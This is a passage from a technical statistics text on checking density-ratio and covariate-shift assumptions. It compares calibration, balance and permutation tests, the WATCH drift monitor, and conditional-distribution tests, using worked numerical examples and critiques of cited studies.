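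*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) compares about 25 tests of this kind on data simulated from five covariate distributions, at sample sizes from 200 to 5,000, with 10,000 repetitions of each scenario. When the model was correct, Stute–Zhu rejected it close to 5% of the time in every setting. The Pearson chi-square test, the deviance test, and an F-test version and a bootstrap version of Hosmer–Lemeshow rejected correct models far too often, and almost every time in the hardest settings. The Pearson and deviance tests compare observed and fitted counts at each distinct combination of covariate values, and with continuous covariates nearly every combination occurs only once.

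The standard Hosmer–Lemeshow test controlled its error rate, but it had less power than the Stute–Zhu test and several others, especially when the model was only slightly wrong.

These rankings carry over to stated ratios only in part, because the benchmark tested models on the data that had produced their coefficients. One example is the *unreliability index*, which fits

$$\log\frac{P(D=1\mid x)}{P(D=0\mid x)} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}$$

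and tests whether $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. It had essentially no power in the benchmark, since maximum likelihood forces a fitted model to have exactly those values on its own data. Nothing forces them on a stated ratio. If the analyst states $x^2$ and the truth is $2x$, the correct slope is 1/2, because $\log x$ is half of $\log x^2$. With 250 inputs per group the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.08, so this test would easily reject $x^2$, and the slope also shows that the exponent is twice what it should be.

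### Older tests of the log-linear model

An older line of tests for the log-linear density ratio model, the model behind LLR, also uses cumulative residuals. *A goodness-of-fit test for logistic regression models based on case-control data* (Qin and Zhang, 1997) started this line with a statistic of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov type. The statistic is the largest gap between the empirical cumulative distribution of the training inputs and a cumulative distribution that gives each input in the whole pool the weight $(1-e(z_i))/n_f$. If the model is right, both estimate the training distribution.

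At any point $x$, the gap between them is the sum of the residuals up to $x$, divided by $n_f$. In the running example, the peak of 20 for $x^2$ becomes a gap of 0.08. With one covariate and an increasing ratio, Qin and Zhang's test and Stute–Zhu are based on the same running total. Qin and Zhang's test uses its largest value, and Stute–Zhu uses its average square.

Cheng and Chu compare smoothed densities instead of cumulative distributions. They also point out weaknesses in two other successors by Zhang. A chi-square version from 1999 can give opposite results depending on how the analyst partitions the inputs. The test in *An information matrix test for logistic regression models based on case-control data* (Zhang, 2001) relies on a chi-square approximation that is often unacceptable with two or more covariates.

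Bondell (2007), in *Testing goodness-of-fit in logistic case-control studies*, also compares two density estimates, and shows that the resulting statistic is a quadratic form in the logistic regression residuals. The squared shifted MMD has this form too. Substituting $e(x)$ into its weights turns it into

$$\frac{1}{n_f^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(d_i-e(z_i)\big)\big(d_j-e(z_j)\big)\,k(z_i,z_j),$$

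where $d_i$ is the label of input $i$. It is large when similar inputs have residuals of the same sign.

The older tests, however, check a family of ratios rather than a specific member of it. Suppose the family is $c\,x^\theta$ and the stated ratio is $x^2$, but the estimate of $\theta$ is near 1. The test correctly indicates that the family fits, although the stated ratio is wrong. The likelihood ratio test in *Hypothesis Testing in the Presence of Multiple Samples under Density Ratio Models* (Cai, Chen and Zidek, 2018) could reject $\theta = 2$, but it assumes that the family is correct.

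### Equal odds, different inputs

A calibration test can pass a badly wrong ratio, because it compares predicted and observed frequencies only among inputs with similar predicted odds. Suppose two covariates are uniform on the unit square in training and the true ratio is $4x_1x_2$, but an analyst overlooks the second covariate and states $2x_1$. The inputs $(0.5, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.9)$ both get weight 1, when their correct weights are 0.2 and 1.8. But the true ratio averages $2x_1$ over all training inputs with the same $x_1$, so the errors cancel within every group that the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can form. The Stute–Zhu total also stays near zero, however large the sample.

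A constant ratio is the extreme case. It predicts the same odds everywhere, and choosing $\lambda$ makes those odds match the overall frequency, so the ratio passes even if the populations are completely different.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory used records of 188 births to fit a model of low birth weight that left out two interactions earlier analysts had found in the same data. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test gave a p-value of 0.26 and the Stute–Zhu test 0.12, and only two of the ten tests they list had p-values below 0.05. The small sample may largely explain the high p-values, and interactions found by searching the same data may be partly noise. A plot of observed against predicted frequencies showed a wave around the diagonal, so they recommend such a plot alongside any test.

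Causal inference offers a remedy. There the classifier's probability is the propensity score, with treated people in place of deployment inputs and controls in place of training inputs, so tests of its specification are tests of a density ratio. *Specification Tests for the Propensity Score* (2016), by Sant'Anna and Song, describes two existing approaches and builds on the first:

- Compare the distribution of the score in the treated and control groups. At a score of $e$, a correct model implies that treated people outnumber controls by $e$ to $1-e$. This is calibration again, with the same weakness.
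- Check *balance*: among people with the same score, the covariates should be distributed alike in both groups.

A balance check detects the mistake on the unit square because, among inputs with $x_1 = 0.5$, the second covariate averages 1/2 in training and 2/3 in deployment. But a balance check alone would pass $x^2$ in the running example, because inputs with the same $x^2$ are identical and so cannot differ between training and deployment.

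Balance and calibration together imply that the label's probability at each input $x$ is $e(x)$. Balance means that the label depends on the input only through the score, and calibration means that this dependence is the stated one. Testing them together is harder in practice. Sant'Anna and Song cite work showing that balancing tests can have the wrong error rate because analysts test many covariates, ignore that the score was estimated, or compare groups that barely overlap. A stated ratio removes only the estimation problem.

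### Averages that a correct ratio must reproduce

Two simpler checks need only averages. The first, described earlier, is that a normalised ratio should average about 1 over the training inputs. For $r(x) = 2x$ and 250 training inputs, this average has a standard error of 0.037, so a value from about 0.93 to 1.07 is within normal sampling variation. The check requires no deployment data, but it tests little because other ratios, such as $3x^2$, also average 1.

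The other check compares the weighted training mean of each feature with its deployment mean. As we saw earlier, comparing the mean input is enough to rule out $3x^2$ in large samples. The comparison has to allow for the extra noise that unequal weights add, and the effective sample size measures that noise.

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Consider the wrong ratio $r(x) = \tfrac13 + 2x^2$. Its average is

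$$\int_0^1\Big(\tfrac13+2x^2\Big)dx = \tfrac13+\tfrac23 = 1,$$

and its weighted mean input is

$$\int_0^1 x\Big(\tfrac13+2x^2\Big)dx = \tfrac16+\tfrac12 = \tfrac23.$$

It passes both checks exactly, but it gives an input of 0 a weight of 0.33 instead of 0, and an input of 1 a weight of 2.33 instead of 2.

Adding $x^2$ to the list of features would help only with large samples. The weighted mean of $x^2$ is 0.511 and the deployment mean is 0.500, and detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 13,000 inputs per group. The share of inputs below 0.1 is more revealing. The wrong ratio implies that 3.4% of deployment inputs fall there, but only 1% do. With 250 deployment inputs, the analyst would expect eight or nine below 0.1 and typically find two or three.

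Passing these checks is even weaker evidence for a ratio fitted by LLR, because the fitting procedure imposes similar conditions on the features. The limiting ratio of LLR in $x$ is wrong, yet it averages 1.016 and gives a weighted mean of 0.678, both close to the correct values.

### Monitoring with WATCH

A correct ratio may be wrong a month later, but repeating an ordinary test to monitor it raises the chance of rejecting it at least once while it is still correct. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, that chance is 93%.

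*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for this setting. Its joint null hypothesis is that the stated ratio is correct and that the outcome still depends on the inputs as it did in training. The monitor therefore needs outcomes as well as inputs. It also needs a score that measures how badly the model predicts each outcome, such as the absolute error.

When a new pair arrives with input $x$ and score $v$, the monitor compares $v$ with the scores $v_i$ of a set of calibration points. If there are no ties, the *weighted conformal p-value* is

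$$p = \frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i>v} r(x_i) + u\,r(x)}{\sum_i r(x_i)+r(x)},$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose $r(x) = x$, the calibration inputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and their errors are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A new input of 0.8 has an error of 0.5. Only the third calibration error is larger, so $p = (0.9 + 0.8u)/2.4$, which lies between 0.38 and 0.71. An unusually large error would give a small p-value.

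If the joint null is true, the p-values are uniform, and the monitor bets against this. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$ after each observation, where $\epsilon$ is $-1$, 0 or 1. With $\epsilon=-1$, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Prinster and colleagues spread the wealth over the three bets and shift it between them as evidence arrives. If the p-values are uniform, the average factor is 1 under any strategy, so the expected wealth after the next observation equals the current wealth. A process with this property is a *martingale*.

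If the p-values are also independent, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. An alarm set at $c = 100$ therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would trigger it if $\epsilon = -1$ throughout.

The proof that the p-values are independent assumes that new observations may depend on past values but not on their order, a condition that the first four versions of the paper omitted. Independent draws satisfy it. However, the implementation stops adding points to the calibration set once it begins weighting, so later p-values share the same calibration points and cannot be exactly independent. With a single calibration point, for example, two new scores from the same distribution both exceed it with probability 1/3, whereas independence would give 1/4. This dependence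 is weak when the calibration set is large, but its effect can build up over a long run, so the $1/c$ bound is only approximate for this implementation.

An alarm, like a rejection in the DRPT on pairs, can mean a changed outcome, a wrong ratio, or both. To help identify the cause, Prinster and colleagues run a second, unweighted monitor on the inputs alone. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, they diagnose a change in the outcome. If both do, they diagnose a shift in the inputs too extreme for the weights to correct. The second diagnosis is less certain, since a mild input shift combined with a changed outcome could also set off both monitors. The input monitor also tests $f = g$, so it would eventually raise an alarm even if the stated ratio were the correct one, $2x$. Testing the stated ratio on recent inputs would be more informative.

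In their experiments, the weights came from a classifier that they kept updating, not from a fixed ratio. On US medical expenditure data, they changed the mix of inputs after 500 of 3,000 observations without harming the model's prediction sets. Only the unweighted monitor raised an alarm. When they changed the outcome instead, on three datasets, the weighted monitor took 116 to 190 observations on average to detect the change. An earlier method that tracks how often prediction sets miss the outcome took 537 to 803.

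The monitor can also miss a wrong ratio. If the model's errors are equally large at all inputs, reweighting the calibration points hardly changes the distribution of their scores. The p-values then stay close to uniform whatever ratio the analyst states.

| Check | Data it needs | Guarantee | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | Training inputs and a normalised ratio | Approximate, in large samples | Wrong ratios that average 1, such as $3x^2$ |
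| Weighted feature means | Inputs from both populations | Approximate, in large samples | Errors that leave the chosen means unchanged, as with $\tfrac13+2x^2$ |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, Stute–Zhu | Inputs from both populations | Valid at any sample size if the labels are redrawn under the stated ratio | Errors that cancel among inputs with equal predicted odds |
| Balance | Inputs from both populations | Approximate; correction needed for many covariates | Wrong odds that depend only on the score, as with $x^2$ |
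| Qin and Zhang | Inputs from both populations | Approximate, by bootstrap | A wrong member of the right family |
| WATCH | Inputs with outcomes, as they arrive | False alarm probability at most $1/c$ if the p-values are independent | Wrong weights that barely change the distribution of scores |

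## Testing a ratio that was itself estimated

The DRPT treats the stated ratio as fixed, but in practice most ratios are fitted to data. An analyst can still test a fitted ratio if the test uses inputs that were not used to fit it.

### Why the fit and the test need different inputs

Suppose an analyst fits LLR in $x$ to 250 inputs from each population in the running example, then runs the DRPT on the same inputs with the difference in means as the statistic. LLR's fitted probabilities reproduce the sum of the deployment inputs. The reshuffled copies follow these probabilities, so the copies' deployment means centre almost exactly on the real deployment mean. A two-sided test will almost never reject, even though the true log-ratio isn't a straight line.

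A flexible model makes this worse. KLR with almost no penalty can give huge weights to the deployment inputs it was trained on and tiny weights to the training inputs. Nearly every copy then equals the real split, so the p-value is close to 1.

Bordino and Berrett therefore split the data:

1. Divide each population's sample at random into a fitting part and a testing part.
2. Fit the ratio on the fitting part, including every choice of features, kernel width and penalty.
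3. Freeze the fitted function $\hat r$.
4. Run the DRPT on the testing part, with $\hat r$ as the stated ratio.

An analyst who has separate unlabelled inputs from both populations can fit the ratio on those and keep the whole sample for testing.

The choices in step 2 matter a good deal. In *Minimax-Optimal Aggregation for Density Ratio Estimation*, Gruber, Holzleitner and colleagues (2026) describe ratio estimators as highly sensitive to their settings, and combine models trained with different settings instead of picking one. Before step 3, the analyst should check that $\hat r$ is positive everywhere, because the DRPT requires it. Methods such as uLSIF can return zero or negative values at some inputs, and raising those values to a small positive floor fixes this.

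A different random split gives a different p-value. Trying several splits and reporting the smallest p-value would break the guarantee.

### A wrong fit or a wrong family

Once the fitting part is set aside, $\hat r$ is an ordinary fixed function, so the DRPT tests $g \propto \hat r f$ with its usual exact guarantee. A rejection means that this particular function is wrong. Whether any member of its family is right is a separate hypothesis:

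$$\text{there is some } r^\star \text{ in the family with } g \propto r^\star f.$$

A test can correctly reject a fitted ratio even when the family it came from contains the true one. Suppose an analyst fits the family $c\,x^\theta$, which contains the true ratio $2x$, to 50 inputs per group. The estimate of $\theta$ has a standard error of about 0.36, so an estimate of 1.36 would not be unusual. With 5,000 test inputs per group, the data determine $\theta$ to within about 0.04, and the test would reject $x^{1.36}$ almost every time. Because the family is correct, the analyst needs more fitting data rather than new features.

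Rejecting an estimated ratio is evidence against the family it was fitted from only if estimation error is too small to explain the rejection. The same issue arises in other fields. *A New Approach to Goodness of Fit for Ergodic Markov Processes* (2026) first tests one fully specified model, and has to extend its large-sample theory to allow for estimated parameters before it can test a whole class of models.

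For a family with one or two parameters, the DRPT can test the family directly, without splitting the data. The analyst builds a 95% confidence set for the parameters, as described earlier, and rejects the family if the set is empty. If the family contains the true ratio, the test rejects it at most 5% of the time. This approach requires extra computation, and it loses some power because it must reject even the best-fitting wrong member.

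Bootstrap tests that refit the model on each simulated dataset are the usual alternative, but some of them don't suit a domain classifier. The statistic in *Bootstrap-Based Goodness-of-Fit Test for Parametric Families of Conditional Distributions* (2024) compares two estimates of the overall distribution of the outcome, one of them based on the model. A domain classifier's outcome is a yes-or-no label, so that distribution is the share of deployment inputs. LLR with an intercept reproduces this share exactly, so the two estimates would always match and the test would never reject.

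Even a valid rejection of the family doesn't show how to fix the model. For logistic regression, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2026) lists a missing variable and a wrong functional form among the possible causes.

### How much estimation error can raise the type I error

Often the analyst doesn't care about $\hat r$ for its own sake. It stands in for a true ratio $r^\star$, and a rejection caused by the gap between the two counts as a type I error. Bordino and Berrett bound the size of this problem with the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $m$ deployment inputs in the testing part,

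$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}\big((\bar r f)^{\otimes m},\, g^{\otimes m}\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is $\hat r$ rescaled so that $\bar r f$ integrates to 1, and $\otimes m$ means $m$ independent draws.

The proof compares the real experiment with an imaginary one in which the $m$ deployment inputs in the testing part are drawn from $\bar r f$ instead of $g$. The fitted ratio is exactly right for the imaginary data, so the DRPT rejects there with probability at most $\alpha$. The two experiments have the same training distribution and the same random reshuffling, so their probabilities of rejection differ by no more than the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sets of $m$ draws.

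The only sample size in the bound is the number of deployment inputs. Swapping the two samples and inverting the ratio leaves the test unchanged but gives a bound that uses the number of training inputs instead. Someone with 10,000 deployment inputs and 250 training inputs to test on would usually do better with the second bound.

To see how large the fitting part must be, it helps to replace the TV with something that adds up over draws. The squared Hellinger distance between two densities is $H^2(p,q) = \int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$, and

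$$\mathrm{TV}(p^{\otimes m},q^{\otimes m}) \le \sqrt{m\,H^2(p,q)}.$$

More test inputs therefore loosen the bound, and more fitting inputs tighten it by shrinking $H^2$.

Bordino and Berrett work this out for ratios in a Sobolev ball, a class of functions with roughly $s$ derivatives of limited size. They require a whole number $s$ greater than $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of covariates, and ratios that lie between two positive constants, which again excludes $2x$. For an estimator that Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan introduced in 2008, $H^2$ then shrinks like $N^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of fitting inputs per group. The extra type I error is at most of order

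$$\sqrt{m\,N^{-2s/(2s+d)}},$$

so it vanishes if $m$ is much smaller than $N^{2s/(2s+d)}$. The first version of their paper, from May 2025, states this condition with the total sample size in place of $m$. That can't be what they meant, since the total exceeds $N$ and the exponent is below 1.

The condition is demanding, but it protects against every possible statistic. The shifted MMD can detect only errors above a certain size, which the previous sections gave as $m^{-2s/(4s+d)}$. If the estimation error, of order $N^{-s/(2s+d)}$, stays well below that, the test should hardly notice it. Comparing the two rates suggests that $m$ needs to be much smaller than $N^{(4s+d)/(4s+2d)}$, which is a weaker requirement. With 10,000 fitting inputs per group and $s = 2$, the two thresholds are:

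| Covariates $d$ | Any statistic, $N^{2s/(2s+d)}$ | Shifted MMD, $N^{(4s+d)/(4s+2d)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 460 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 190 | 1,400 |

Both columns leave out unknown constants, so they show how the requirement scales, not what sample size to use. The second column also comes from a rough argument, not a theorem. It is consistent with Bordino and Berrett's remark that less extreme splits may do just as well in practice.

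The thresholds fall with $d$ because flexible estimators need far more data in high dimensions. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* builds the ratio from projections of the covariates to reduce this need. A correctly specified LLR avoids the problem because its $H^2$ shrinks like $1/N$ for any fixed number of features, so $m$ only has to be much smaller than $N$.

### LLR and uLSIF on the running example

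Bordino and Berrett tried the procedure on the two populations of the running example. They fitted the ratio by LLR or uLSIF to an independent sample of size $N$, then ran the DRPT at the 5% level on 250 test inputs per group, using the shifted MMD with a Gaussian kernel. The first version of the paper gives these rejection rates over 200 repetitions:

| Fitting sample $N$ | Ratio fitted by LLR | Ratio fitted by uLSIF | True ratio, $2x$ |
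|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.520 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 0.250 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.085 | 0.050 |
| 2,000 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

They call these type I errors because the data came from the true ratio. But if the null hypothesis is that the fitted function is right, every LLR rejection is correct. Rejecting the whole log-linear family would also be correct, since no log-linear function of $x$ equals $2x$.

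Bordino and Berrett say that LLR does not improve as $N$ grows, and attribute this to its misspecification. Their figures only partly support this. With 200 repetitions, a rate of 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.035, so the fall from 0.520 to 0.250 and then to 0.065 is far too large to be chance. Under misspecification, the rate should fall at first and then level off above 5%, because LLR approaches its limiting ratio instead of the true one. The rates at the two largest sample sizes are compatible with levelling off at around 10%, though the rise from 0.065 to 0.140 is larger than chance would usually produce.

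Much of the early inflation would occur even with a correct model. Suppose the family is right, with a single slope to estimate, and the statistic responds mainly to that slope. The fitted slope misses the truth by an error with variance $V/N$. The test sample adds noise of its own with variance $V/m$, but the reshuffled copies reflect only this second part. The discrepancy therefore has $1 + m/N$ times the variance that the test allows for. For $m = 250$, a two-sided 5% test would reject this often:

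- 29% of the time at $N = 100$;
- 19% at $N = 200$;
- 8% at $N = 1{,}000$;
- 6% at $N = 2{,}000$.

LLR's figures roughly follow this pattern but start higher. uLSIF's figure of 0.095 at $N = 100$ is much lower than the calculation suggests, perhaps because its penalty makes the fit more stable. Alternatively, all 200 repetitions may have used a single fit, which the paper's description doesn't rule out. Each entry would then depend on one random fitting sample, which could also explain why LLR did worse at 2,000 than at 1,000.

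Bordino and Berrett see the rate for uLSIF approaching 5%, but it shows no clear trend across the four sample sizes. It averages 7.5%, which is mild inflation.

### How pessimistic the bound is

The bound is far above the rejection rates in the experiment. LLR's limiting ratio, about $0.2555\,e^{2.328x}$, gives a deployment density whose total variation distance from $2x$ is 0.077 for a single draw and, by a normal approximation, about 0.9 for 250 draws. With 250 draws, the bound therefore allows a rejection rate of about 95%, compared with the 6.5% and 14% in the experiment. The simpler Hellinger version gives 1.75, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. Even with only one deployment input in the testing part, the bound would be 13%.

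Part of the gap arises because the bound allows for a tester who knows the training density $f$ exactly and knows what error to look for. The DRPT doesn't use $f$, only how the pooled inputs divide between the groups. With 250 inputs per group, the most sensitive statistic it could use would reject the limiting ratio roughly 80% of the time.

The rest comes from the shifted MMD. The test compares the real training density $f$ with the density $h$ that the stated ratio predicts. For LLR's limiting ratio and equal sample sizes, the fitting conditions force $h$ to have the same mean as $f$, so the two densities differ only in curvature. The density $f$ is 1 throughout, while $h$ is 0.80 at $x = 0$, 1.10 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.83 at $x = 1$. A Gaussian kernel of moderate width gives less weight to this difference in curvature than to a difference in means, so LLR has already removed the kind of error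 that the test detects most easily.

Worst-case bounds have the same weakness in related tests. In *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether one input still carries information about an outcome once the other inputs are known. These tests redraw the input from its distribution given the others, which usually has to be estimated, just as the DRPT redraws the groups with an estimated ratio. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues call the existing bounds too pessimistic in practice because they hold for the worst possible statistic, and derive tighter bounds that shrink faster with more data. The new bounds are for conditional independence tests and don't apply directly to the DRPT, but they suggest that a bound specific to the shifted MMD could be much more useful than the general one.

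Until there is one, simulation is a better guide. The analyst can treat the fitted ratio as the truth, create deployment samples by resampling the training inputs with probabilities proportional to it, and repeat the fitting and testing on each simulated dataset. Comparing the share of rejections with the test's nominal level gives an estimate of the inflation due to estimation error. This estimate doesn't include the effect of misspecification, because the true ratio in the simulation always belongs to the family being fitted.

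### How large to make the testing part

The calculation for a single slope also shows what different splits cost when the family is right. An even split leads to false rejections about 17% of the time. With 80% of the data for fitting the figure is 8%, and with 90% it is 6%. (Experiments on conditional tests have used an 80/20 split.)

A small testing part keeps false rejections down partly by seeing very little. This is how often the DRPT would reject LLR's limiting ratio with the most sensitive statistic possible:

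| Test inputs per group | Approximate chance of rejecting LLR's limiting ratio |
|---|---|
| 25 | 15% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 250 | 80% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% |

The shifted MMD does not target this error and does worse. With 500 inputs per group and a 90/10 split, only 50 per group are left for testing, so a wrong model would usually pass. With enough test data, the same model would fail almost every time, even though its weights would be no worse.

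No split between fitting and testing solves this for a small dataset. An analyst with 500 inputs per group might do better to test the family directly, or to fit a second model with an extra feature such as $\log x$ and see whether it predicts held-out labels better. With 100,000 per group, even a 90/10 split leaves 10,000 for testing, which is enough to reject ratios whose errors are too small to matter. The analyst should then report the size of the error alongside the p-value, for example as the gap between each feature's weighted training mean and its deployment mean.

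## Checking that the outcome still depends on the inputs in the same way

The correct input ratio does not justify reweighting labelled data if the outcome depends on the inputs differently in deployment. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 with probability $x$ in training and $1-x$ in deployment. The weights $2x$ are correct for the inputs, but the reweighted training data give an estimated rate of 1s that is twice the true rate in deployment.

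As derived earlier, the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way exactly when the joint densities differ only by the input ratio, so an analyst can test $g(x,y) \propto r(x)f(x,y)$ on pairs of input and outcome. Integrating both sides over $y$ gives $g(x) \propto r(x)f(x)$, so the hypothesis can hold only if the stated ratio is also correct for the inputs. A wrong ratio therefore cannot offset a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs and make the hypothesis true.

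With a known ratio, the DRPT tests this hypothesis with its usual exact guarantee. It reshuffles whole pairs, with probabilities that depend on $x$ but not on $y$. In the example with equal groups, the reshuffled copies have 1s for about 43% of deployment outcomes and 40% of training outcomes, compared with 33% and 50% in the real data. With 250 pairs per group, the difference between the two rates in the real data is more than four standard deviations from its typical value in the copies, so the test would almost certainly reject.

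### No test works without assumptions

The input ratio is usually unknown, which makes the problem much harder. Lee and colleagues consider tests for continuous inputs and outcomes that reject with probability at most $\alpha$ whenever the outcome given the input has the same distribution in both populations. They prove that any such test has power at most $\alpha$ against *every* pair of populations in which that distribution differs. A 5% test with this guarantee therefore does no better than rejecting at random one time in twenty. This holds at every sample size, even if the inputs and outcomes are bounded.

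This is because a tiny alteration of the data can make the hypothesis true. In the example, we can change the tenth decimal place of every input, in both populations, to an even digit if the outcome is 1 and an odd digit if it is 0. This moves no input by more than a billionth. The input now determines the outcome by the same rule in both populations, so the distribution of the outcome given the input is the same in both. A test that rejects the original data will almost always reject the altered data too, where the rejection is a type I error. Its power against the change in the original data therefore can't exceed its type I error rate.

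Every test misses some alteration, even one designed to check the tenth decimal place. For continuous outcomes, the proof divides the input range into narrow intervals and each interval into pieces, one for each band of outcomes. It then moves each input to the piece of its interval that matches its outcome.

Shah and Peters proved a similar theorem for conditional independence tests in 2020, but for data with random group labels rather than the fixed group sizes used here. To connect the two problems, Lee and colleagues imagine a very large sample with random labels, which almost certainly contains enough pairs from each population. Applying a two-sample test to the first $n_f$ pairs from one population and the first $n_g$ from the other gives a conditional independence test. If the two-sample test had power above $\alpha$, this would contradict the earlier theorem.

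### Assumptions that make it possible

The alteration hides the changed outcome in the input ratio. For inputs near 0.9, the altered ratio is 0.2 where the tenth digit is even and 16.2 where it is odd. An analyst who knows that the ratio is $2x$ can rule out such populations, so the theorem does not apply to the DRPT with a known ratio.

Assuming that the ratio is smooth enough to estimate also rules them out. The weighted MMD test of Lee and colleagues requires the mean squared error of the estimated ratio to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the fitting sample. That is possible if the ratio has more than $d/2$ derivatives, where $d$ is the number of inputs, which means more than three derivatives with 6 inputs and more than forty with 81. Their classifier test requires a faster rate, which a correctly specified parametric model can achieve if most of the data go to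 fitting the ratio.

Another option is to make assumptions about the outcome. Moskvichev and colleagues assume that averages of functions of the outcome vary smoothly with the input. This rules out the altered data, in which the average outcome jumps between 0 and 1 from one digit to the next. The problem also disappears if the inputs take only a few values, because the analyst can then use an ordinary two-sample test to compare outcomes at each value.

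The data can't confirm a smoothness assumption, since altered and unaltered data look the same. Analysts have to justify it from what they know about the inputs and the outcome.

### Tests that weight by the input ratio

If the ratio is unknown, the analyst again splits the data, fits $\hat r(x)$ to the inputs in one part and runs the DRPT on the pairs in the other. Bordino and Berrett point out that errors in the estimated ratio are the only source of extra type I error. The tests below, by contrast, also approximate the distribution of their statistic.

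**Weighted classifier.** The analyst trains a classifier to tell training pairs from deployment pairs, weighting each training pair by $\hat r(x)$. On held-out data, let $A$ be the share of deployment pairs that the classifier labels correctly. Give each training pair a score of $\hat r(x)$ if the classifier labels it correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ be the average score. If the outcome still depends on the inputs in the same way and the ratio is right, weighted training pairs are distributed like deployment pairs, so $A + B$ averages 1 for any classifier. The test divides $A + B - 1$ by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

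In the example, the best classifier labels a pair as deployment if $x$ is above 0.5 and the outcome is 0, or if $x$ is below 0.5 and the outcome is 1. Both $A$ and $B$ then average 0.75. In general, the largest possible value of $A + B$ is 1 plus the total variation distance between $g(x,y)$ and $r(x)f(x,y)$. That distance is 0.5 here. The test needs separate data for the classifier, the ratio and the final comparison.

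The **weighted MMD** test applies a kernel to input-outcome pairs and compares deployment pairs with weighted training pairs. The quadratic version uses every combination of points and gets its cut-off from a bootstrap. Faster versions divide the data into blocks, average the results and use a cut-off from the normal distribution. They have less power but are less sensitive to errors in the ratio.

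**Conformal test.** Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, rank pairs by a score. Their score is an estimate of $f(y \mid x)/g(y \mid x)$, which tends to be low for deployment pairs if the outcome has changed. Each of $K$ deployment pairs gets its own batch of training pairs. Its p-value is the weighted share of the batch with lower scores, with a random adjustment for ties and for the pair itself, much as in WATCH. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and uniform, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The statistic is

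$$T = \sqrt{12K}\,\big(\tfrac12 - \bar U\big),$$

where $\bar U$ is their average. With 100 deployment pairs and an average of 0.42, $T$ is 2.8, well above the 5% cut-off of 1.64.

The test estimates two ratios, but only the input ratio affects its validity. Hu and Lei prove that the type I error approaches the chosen level for any score if the error in the input ratio shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt K$. A poor score only reduces power. In their simulations with five inputs, random forests estimated the weights badly, and the test rejected too many true hypotheses in every model.

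Hu and Lei suggest treating a high error rate of the domain classifier on new data as a warning sign. But the error rate also depends on how much the populations overlap. In the running example, the best possible classifier is wrong 37.5% of the time, even though its probabilities give the exact ratio. Testing the fitted ratio on new inputs is a better check.

### Reducing the effect of a wrong ratio

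Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, correct a later version of the conformal test, which compares every training pair $(x,y)$ with every deployment pair $(x',y')$. Let $a$ be 1 if the training pair has the lower score and 0 otherwise. If the outcome is unchanged, $r(x)\,a$ averages 1/2. The debiased version averages

$$\hat r(x)\,a + \hat\alpha(x') - \hat r(x)\,\hat\alpha(x),$$

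where $\alpha(x)$ is the probability that $a = 1$ for a training pair with input $x$. With the correct ratio, the added terms cancel on average, by the weighting identity. With an estimated one, the bias is

$$E_f\big[(\hat r(X)-r(X))(\alpha(X)-\hat\alpha(X))\big].$$

If both estimates have a root mean squared error of 0.1, the bias is at most 0.01, and it is zero if either estimate is exactly right. Moskvichev and colleagues use the same principle in a kernel estimate of the difference between two conditional distributions.

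The correction helps most when there are many inputs. With 500 inputs and a sample of 250 for estimation and testing, the uncorrected test rejected a true hypothesis 61% of the time and the debiased test 15%. With a sample of 2,000, the rates were 25% and 7.6%. With five inputs, both tests controlled the false rejection rate, but at a sample size of 250 the debiased test had 64% power and the uncorrected test 32%.

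### The route through conditional independence

Another approach is to pool the pairs and label each with its population $D$. The outcome depends on the inputs in the same way across populations exactly when $Y$ is independent of $D$ given $X$, so any conditional independence test can check this. One such test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts $Y$ and $D$ separately from $X$, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation, and tests whether the products have mean zero. It can miss a change in the spread of the outcome. In one simulation where the main change was in the variance, it rejected 4% of the time at $n = 2{,}000$, while a kernel test called RCIT rejected 98%.

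These tests assume random labels, but the group sizes here are fixed. Lee and colleagues therefore draw a group size from a binomial distribution and discard observations to match it. One version of the procedure keeps 341 of 400 observations when each group has 200, and 3,785 of 4,000 when each has 2,000. This step made little difference to the type I error rate of the generalised covariance measure, but in one setting it reduced RCIT's from 50% to 5% at $n = 2{,}000$.

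Some kernel tests compare the conditional distributions directly, without a density ratio or this conversion. They performed well in many of the simulations but took more than 300 seconds at $n = 2{,}000$, compared with 0.2 seconds or less for RCIT.

### Diamonds and superconductors

Lee and colleagues tried these methods on the diamond and superconductor data described earlier. The outcome is the price of a diamond or the critical temperature of a superconductor. They made the hypothesis true by drawing both groups' outcomes at random from the whole dataset, and false by drawing one group's outcomes with probability proportional to $e^{-y}$, which favours low values.

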